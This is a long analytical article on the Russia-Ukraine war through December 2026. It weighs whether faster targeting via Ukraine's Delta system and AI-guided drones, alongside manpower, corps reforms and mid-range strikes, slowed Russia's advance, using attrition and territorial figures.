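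ISW was much more sceptical three months later. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested these drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". Quadcopters struggled to get close enough to lock on, and the software had trouble following moving targets. FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS had given an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Russia had similar trouble with the Lancet. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

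Both accounts could be right if they count different flights. Suppose 40 per cent of drones get close enough to lock on and 75 per cent of those hit. The success rate is 75 per cent from lock-on but only 30 per cent from launch, which is no better than many crews manage without the software. Pilots' preferences also depend on whether they still have video. An experienced Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that the unit's pilots would never use the lock while they had video, because it made them far less effective against most targets. Operators generally thought it helped against air defences, other drones and EW antennas, whose outlines are fairly regular. Terminal guidance therefore seems to be a good backup for a pilot who is about to lose the signal, though manual control is often more effective until then.

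The technology was also rare at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. The defence ministry's August 2026 statement suggests that it has since become common, so ISW's verdict on scale is probably out of date. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and some of its designs can now find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) of 5 December. The strike shows the technology in operational use, but flying to a city is easier than following a truck along a tree line.

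### Fewer targets in the open

Armies also learned to expose fewer targets. In May 2023 Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern axis alone. From 1 to 24 August 2025 it found only 23 within 70 km of the entire front, according to Watling. Systems that could find and strike a tank in minutes therefore had very few tanks to target in those weeks. Losses explain some of the fall, and Russia later used more tanks again, mostly in deliberate attacks.

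Russian infantry now often infiltrates in groups of two to five. The soldiers hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat, carry several days of supplies and follow radio directions from a command post that tracks them by drone. One hit kills at most a few soldiers, and searching for these groups keeps Ukrainian drones busy in front of their own lines, where Russian forces can look for the pilots. When bad weather reduces Ukrainian surveillance, larger groups follow on motorbikes and buggies. RBC-Ukraine reported that in autumn 2025 Russia combined infiltration with drone attacks on supply routes and repeated small assaults, and advanced towards Pokrovsk, Oleksandrivka and Huliaipole.

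An army that can't safely gather its tanks finds it hard to attack with them. Russia's dispersal is therefore partly a success for Ukrainian targeting, even though it leaves fewer targets to hit. The Russian method also relies on accepting infantry losses at a rate that Ukraine, with fewer recruits, could hardly sustain.

Ukraine's artillery has also had to hide. Crews dig single guns into tree lines behind mesh screens, bring them forward to fire and rarely shoot more than ten rounds. Unless ordered to fire anyway, they first check for Russian drones overhead and wait if they find one. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe some crews keeping a "cold" hide for shelter and several "hot" ones for firing. The Khartiia figure presumably describes a crew that is free to shoot. A crew with a drone overhead could take much longer, even when Delta shows a target.

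Digging in protects soldiers well against small drones but makes them easier targets for heavier weapons. Russia dropped more than 40,000 glide bombs in 2024, about 109 a day, from aircraft 40 to 70 km away. The bombs are mostly guided by satellite navigation, so they are poorly suited to hitting moving vehicles but accurate enough against bunkers and other fixed positions, where speed matters little. They became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

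### Russia's kill chain

Russia could strike quickly before Ukraine had Delta. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that in 2014 and 2015, at Donetsk airport and Debaltseve in the Donbas, Russian forces routinely went from detecting a target to firing on it within minutes. These were small battles in confined areas that Russia could fill with sensors, and its battalions had reconnaissance and artillery that a higher headquarters would normally control.

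The system broke down on a larger front in 2022, though not everywhere. Ukrainian gunners told Watling and Reynolds that accurate Russian fire arrived three to five minutes after a drone spotted them, the same range the Khartiia officer now gives for Ukrainian artillery. The Russian time apparently includes the shell's flight. When Russia relied on radio direction finding, sound or radar instead, the fire took about half an hour and was inaccurate. Some soldiers remembered delays of close to three hours. Secure radios were scarce, and many replacements didn't know the fire-control system. As a result, crews followed up its messages by mobile phone, and control moved to more senior officers. Russia could already match today's Ukrainian speed when it had a drone overhead and a competent crew, but not consistently.

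Russia then had to find a cheaper way to hit guns. Ukraine's Western rockets were destroying ammunition depots, and its Western artillery was more accurate and sometimes outranged Russia's. Russian units turned to the Lancet, whose early versions could reach 40 km. A pro-Russian website recorded 898 Lancet strikes in 2022 and 2023 together and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of them on artillery. By then, crews routinely shelled a position to suppress it, then sent Lancets one after another until one hit. If none did, a drone might direct laser-guided shells onto the target. When Ukraine rushed reinforcements to Kharkiv region in May 2024, Lancets caught many vehicles in the open or still on their transporters. The routine made up for misses with repeated attacks, which depended more on a good supply of munitions than on very fast decisions.

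The Lancet didn't replace mass artillery fire. In three sectors, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found somewhat less Russian shelling in weeks with more Lancet strikes (correlations of about −0.3). When they tested whether the strikes came before the drops in shelling, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. Russia also kept buying shells in large quantities.

Russia also did not need its own version of Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield system, to do this. In June 2025 ISW judged that Russia was still trying to catch up with Delta. Russia had narrowed the gap mainly by copying Ukrainian drone tactics. Ukraine copied Russia too, and in February 2024 its digital minister promised an equivalent of Russia's Lancet drone.

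Rubicon, a Russian centre set up to develop new drone tactics, attacks the people and equipment that make Ukrainian targeting fast. Its main targets at the front, to depths of up to 40 km, are drones and their crews, the radars that detect drones, EW and communications equipment, and supply routes. Its strikes force jammers back, which clears the way for attacks on drone crews. Rubicon finds these crews partly by locating their powerful antennas. It reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. This may be an extreme case, but such a brigade would have lost most of its ability to see and strike, even with full access to Delta.

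The threat also slows crews that survive it. Russian attacks have forced Ukrainian pilots further from the front, so their drones can't fly as far beyond it, and most FPV kills now happen within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions. At 100 km/h, a drone launched from 10 km behind the line takes three minutes longer to reach its target than one launched from 5 km. Khartiia's gunners, at their best, now take the same three minutes to fire their first round after a report.

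## Did faster targeting change the course of the war?

Russia's offensive stalled in 2026, and faster targeting probably helped to stall it. It is hard to say how much, because Delta reached most combat units at about the time that Ukraine reorganised its army, gained an edge in drone numbers and began hitting supply roads far behind the front. The case for speed needs three things to be true:

1. Quicker strikes produce more hits.
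2. More hits push Russia's losses above the number of soldiers it can recruit.
3. Once losses exceed recruitment, Russian attacks weaken and the advance stalls.

All three are plausible, but any of them can fail. A faster map doesn't help a unit hit more targets if the unit has no working drones left. Russia can replace more of the people it loses by paying bigger signing bonuses. And a slowly shrinking army can keep advancing for a long time if the opposing army is shrinking too.

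### Kyiv in 2022 and the Russian advance of 2024–25

The defence of Kyiv, where Honchar's volunteers plotted Russian columns on Delta, is the best early evidence that faster targeting helped. But Russia gave up on Kyiv after about five weeks, far too soon for recruitment to matter, so the battle isn't a test of the argument about attrition. The columns were also unusually easy targets, strung out along a few roads, and Ukraine's gunners would have hit many of them even with a slower system.

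The next few years fit the argument less well. Russia took about a third more territory in 2025 than in 2024, even though Delta became mandatory that year and spread to about 90 per cent of combat units. Russia was still advancing steadily in August 2025, when Shmyhal credited the system with more than 2,000 destroyed targets a day.

In *Ukraine Turns the Tide* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, Watling attributes Russia's advance mostly to its ability to replace its losses. Russia suffered some 23,000 casualties a month through 2025 but recruited more soldiers than it lost for most of that year, so it could step up its assaults. Ukraine was losing slightly more soldiers than it could replace, and its lines grew thinner every month. Russia might have advanced even faster without Delta, but that is a weaker claim than the one Bondar and Tsvok make. Thousands of recorded hits a day were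 not enough to stop the advance while Russia could replace its losses.

### How much did Russia slow down?

ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) gives two rates of Russian advance for early 2026, with and without areas that Russian soldiers have infiltrated but don't control. Froman's figure of 4.6 sq km a day includes those areas. Russia Matters' *Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026) notes that ISW recently changed its method to discount some Russian claims, which could account for part of the fall in the rate. Figures from DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping group, can help check this.

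| Period | Measured by | Average Russian gain, sq km a day |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | ISW | 13.2 |
| January–April 2025 | ISW | 9.76 |
| January–April 2026 | ISW, without infiltrated areas | 2.9 |
| 1 January–21 May 2026 | ISW, with infiltrated areas | 4.6 |
| 14 July–31 December 2025 | DeepState | 12.7 |
| 1 January–20 June 2026 | DeepState | 4.3 |
| 1 May–20 June 2026 | DeepState | 1.3 |

ISW found that Russia lost more territory than it gained in March, April and May, while DeepState found a Russian gain in every month. But both found that Russia's advance had slowed sharply. By DeepState's measure, Russia advanced about two-thirds more slowly in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025.

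### The arithmetic of replacement

Western officials estimated that Russia lost about 9,000 more soldiers than it recruited in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ISW. By August, the gap was 6,000 a month and Russia was recruiting about 1,000 soldiers a day, Walker (2026) reported in *Russia ‘losing 6,000 more troops in Ukraine each month’*. Those figures imply losses of about 36,000 a month, close to the 35,000 that NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte gave in July, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal.

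Watling puts the Russian force attacking Ukraine at over 600,000, so a monthly gap of 6,000 is about 1 per cent of it. From December to April, a monthly gap of 6,000 to 9,000 would have removed 30,000 to 45,000 soldiers, or 5 to 7.5 per cent. A reduction of that size is unlikely to have slowed the army's advance by two-thirds on its own. But the losses fall mostly on the assault infantry. If they are a fifth of the force, a gap of 1 per cent overall is 5 per cent of the assault infantry each month, or about a quarter in five months, which could matter a great deal.

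The calculation also depends on how many of the wounded return. If 24,000 of the 36,000 monthly losses are wounded and a quarter of them go back to their units, those 6,000 soldiers close the gap. If most of the losses are deaths, very few return. Estimates from the autumn lean towards the second case. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Loses More Troops in a Month in Ukraine Than USSR Lost* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, spoke in October of about 25,000 Russians killed a month. Political Wire's *Russia Faces ‘Unsustainable’ Losses* (2026) quotes the American ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, who in November put the monthly figures at 30,000 to 35,000 dead and 20,000 to 25,000 recruits. On his figures, the gap would be 5,000 to 15,000 a month before counting anyone too badly wounded to return.

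Ukraine's count implies a much faster decline. If Russia recruited 30,000 soldiers in November and lost 68,104, its force shrank by about 38,000, or more than 6 per cent, in one month. At that rate it would halve in about eight months. One record month reported by a party to the war is not a sound basis for extrapolation, but the rate matters because an army can carry on for years while shrinking by 1 per cent a month, but not by 6 per cent.

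Recruitment can also fall for reasons that have little to do with Ukrainian targeting. Russia needed 1,100 to 1,150 recruits a day to meet its 2026 target but got only 940 a day in the first three months, according to "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project that encourages Russian soldiers to surrender. That shortfall of 4,800 to 6,300 a month is about as large as the whole gap between losses and recruitment that Western officials reported in August. If Russia had met its target, its losses might barely have exceeded its intake. Heavy casualties presumably put some recruits off, so the strikes may have widened the gap by reducing recruitment as well as increasing losses. But offering recruits too little money could cause the same shortfall.

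### Competing explanations for 2026

Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta gets some of the credit for nearly halting Russian advances. Watling's article on the same slowdown starts with Ukrainian manpower and doesn't mention Delta or AI. Ukraine was mobilising about 30,000 people a month, but fewer than half usually reached the front, and by the start of 2026 more than 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. From mid-2025 the army set up over a dozen corps, each responsible for several brigades and for training the soldiers it would lead. Some units lengthened basic training from five weeks to eight. In the first months of 2026, combat units were gaining more people than they lost.

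Watling also credits units that learned to use infantry, drones, artillery and armour together, as in the advances at Kupiansk in autumn 2025 and Huliaipole in spring 2026. Russia was sending soldiers into assaults after two days to two weeks of training. Its high pay attracted unskilled recruits but not enough drone operators, and officers took bribes from soldiers who wanted to avoid combat.

According to Watling, senior Russian commanders often don't know where their own troops are, so they send artillery and drones to the wrong places. Their information is bad because officers have an incentive to report success, and because planners' maps don't suit a front where both sides' positions are mixed together in a belt some 18 miles (29 km) wide. Faster decisions wouldn't fix the bad information and could easily make the problem worse. A roughly accurate shared map helps an army a great deal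 even if it saves no time.

ISW credits Delta mainly with helping staffs see Russian weaknesses and plan operations over weeks, but gives more weight to drone superiority. Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Zelensky's office, said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. A Russian military blogger claimed that Ukraine had sent 300 to 400 drones at once into a small area during its February counterattacks in Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukrainian forces also targeted Russian drone crews, as Rubicon had targeted theirs, and hit 117 launch positions in one 24-hour period in May. With fewer Russian drones overhead, Ukrainian armour got as far as 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions in March. ISW thinks this would have been impossible a year earlier.

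Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces recorded over 2,000 hits on each of three days in mid-May. More drones and fewer enemy drone crews could explain those numbers even if decisions got no faster.

SpaceX cut off Russian users of Starlink on 1 February, which surely also helped Ukraine's counterattack. The cutoff left Russian units struggling to communicate and pushed drone crews onto antennas that were easier to find. But it can't have prompted the counterattack, which ISW says began no later than 29 January. ISW concludes that there is "no single reason" for Ukraine's success.

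Watling and ISW mostly agree on what produced Ukraine's advantage, and both give much of the credit to the new corps and strikes behind the front. They differ more over how long the advantage might last. Russia will need a long time to fix an army full of badly trained soldiers, but it can copy or counter a drone. In May, one Russian blogger thought Russia was unlikely to adapt to Ukraine's newest strike drone within six to 12 months.

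The timing doesn't help choose between the explanations. Delta became mandatory in August 2025, and by then Ukraine had begun its campaign to kill Rubicon's operators. The corps were forming during that year, and Russian losses overtook recruitment in December. Comparing similar brigades that adopted Delta or joined a corps at different times might separate their effects, but nobody has published such a comparison.

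### Does middle strike depend on fast decisions?

Ukraine uses the term "middle strike" for attacks on supplies and air defences behind the front, to a depth of about 100 km or more. The accounts that stress these strikes would support the case for speed if the strikes also depended on fast targeting. Some of the strikes do, though not in the way that a shared map speeds up artillery.

Suppose a scout reports a truck on a highway 100 km behind the front. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs an hour to get there, by which time a truck moving at 60 km/h could be 60 km away. Cutting the time to issue the order from 20 minutes to four would still leave the drone far too late. Ukrainian crews avoid this delay by sending the drone before they have found a target. Russian officials began noticing the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of 150 km, in March 2026, and in May Ukrainian crews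 were using it to patrol supply roads. The operator sees a truck on live video and has perhaps seconds to decide whether to attack. Such a fast decision is possible because the drone is already over the road and has a satellite link that Russian jamming can't easily break. Russian bloggers also credit the Hornet's AI. They may be right, but they may also find it easier to blame foreign technology than Russian air defences.

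Radars, depots and railway wagons stay in place for longer. For most such targets, good reconnaissance and patient planning matter more than saving minutes. ISW collected visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air defences and radars between November 2025 and May 2026, and located 89 of them. Each radar Ukraine destroyed made it easier for the next drone to get through.

Footage from May shows at least 35 vehicles hit near the highways to Crimea and Donetsk, and footage from March and April shows at least ten freight trains and rail fuel tankers damaged or hit. These are minimum counts, but even several times as many trucks would be a small part of what supplies an army of 600,000. The threat of being hit probably disrupts more traffic than the hits do. Drivers who take a longer route or wait for fog deliver less ammunition to the front, and counts of hits don't include that loss.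 On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted civilian trucks on one of the highways to Crimea, and a Russian blogger wrote that the army could no longer safely use the road between Horlivka and Donetsk.

### Reasons for doubt

Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Evolution Not Revolution* in February 2024 that drones had changed the fighting in Ukraine gradually, without transforming war. That was before Ukraine built drones by the million, so her judgement of how much they matter on the battlefield needs updating. Her point that each side adapts to the other still holds, as Russia's jammers, fibre-optic drones and Rubicon drone unit show.

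RUSI's researchers have two related objections. Watling concluded from fieldwork in 2025 that drones need artillery and infantry alongside them, since a drone can kill the soldiers in a trench but can't occupy it. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans object that better strikes haven't brought Russia breakthroughs. This does limited damage to the Ukrainian case, because Russia needs breakthroughs to reach its aims, while Ukraine mostly needs to prevent them. Quick strikes on small groups crossing open ground are very useful for preventing breakthroughs, but much less useful for retaking land Russia already holds.

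Russia Matters rejects the idea that the war had turned by June 2026. Besides DeepState's figures, it cites armoured vehicle losses that Oryx, a Dutch open-source project, confirmed from images. Between early January and early June, Oryx added 217 Russian and 411 Ukrainian vehicles to its list. Ukraine was attacking with armour again while Russia largely sent infantry on foot, so the gap may have more to do with which side exposed its vehicles than with which side was winning. The figures are still a reason not to judge attrition by Russian casualties alone. Russia Matters also notes that experts have predicted a Russian shortage of soldiers since the first year of the war.

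Russia Matters is less convincing when it argues that Russia must have been replacing its soldiers because it kept taking ground. An army can advance while it shrinks, at least for a while. Russia Matters also defines a turning point as a specific moment or short period, so the "subtle turn in several trends" that Watling describes would not count as one even if it happened.

Advocates of faster targeting often cite the Hedgehog exercise, held in Estonia in May 2025. It is good evidence of what fast targeting does to an army that hasn't learned to hide, but much weaker evidence about Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported that about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy, using Delta to share what their drones detected, "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in simulated strikes in about half a day. The NATO troops had left vehicles and tents in plain view, and NATO planners have good reason to worry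 about the result. Russia had years of practice at hiding by then and had moved most of its tanks away from the front. A simulated strike also succeeds whenever the umpires allow it, whereas most of Ukraine's real FPV drones were missing their targets.

### The front in December 2026

The slowdown has lasted. Russia lost a net 27.29 sq km in October, according to the *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, by Critical Threats and ISW. Saillofest reports that ISW's figures show a net Russian loss of about 300 sq km from March to November, despite a small gain in November. Костенко cites a count by Black Bird Group, a conflict-monitoring organisation, that puts the loss at 257 sq km in the last three months alone. Both losses are small compared with the roughly 117,000 sq km that DeepState showed under Russian control in June. At 300 sq km every nine months, Ukraine would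 need almost 300 years to recover that territory.

The front has moved more in some sectors. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that in Operation Vivaldi, a methodical offensive over several months, Ukrainian forces pushed Russia's 20th Army back 12 to 15 km, from the outskirts of Sviatohirsk to Zarichne. Russia concentrated on Dobropillia, a small town in the west of Donetsk region, and hasn't broken through. Jomini of the West thinks it 80 to 95 per cent likely that the autumn offensive in the Donbas is over, although Russian-held ground is only 1.4 km from the road north out of Dobropillia.

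The most direct evidence for the view that finding and hitting soldiers faster matters also came that autumn. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, said infiltration was working less well because Ukrainian forces had become better at detecting and killing infiltrators and because Russia had fewer soldiers to send. Al Jazeera reported his remarks alongside ISW figures showing that Russian attacks around Dobropillia fell from 30 a day in October to 17. Yet Ukraine's count of Russian losses across the front rose by a quarter. If that count is accurate, Ukraine was probably killing or wounding more soldiers per attack, or hitting more of them behind the front. Better detection would explain the first possibility and mid-range strikes would explain the second, but either could have happened without a faster order to fire.

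Russia and Ukraine can both still commit reserves at Dobropillia. In October Putin said that Kyiv planned to hold the rest of the Donbas for another year and a half, and that the Russian army would take it "much faster".
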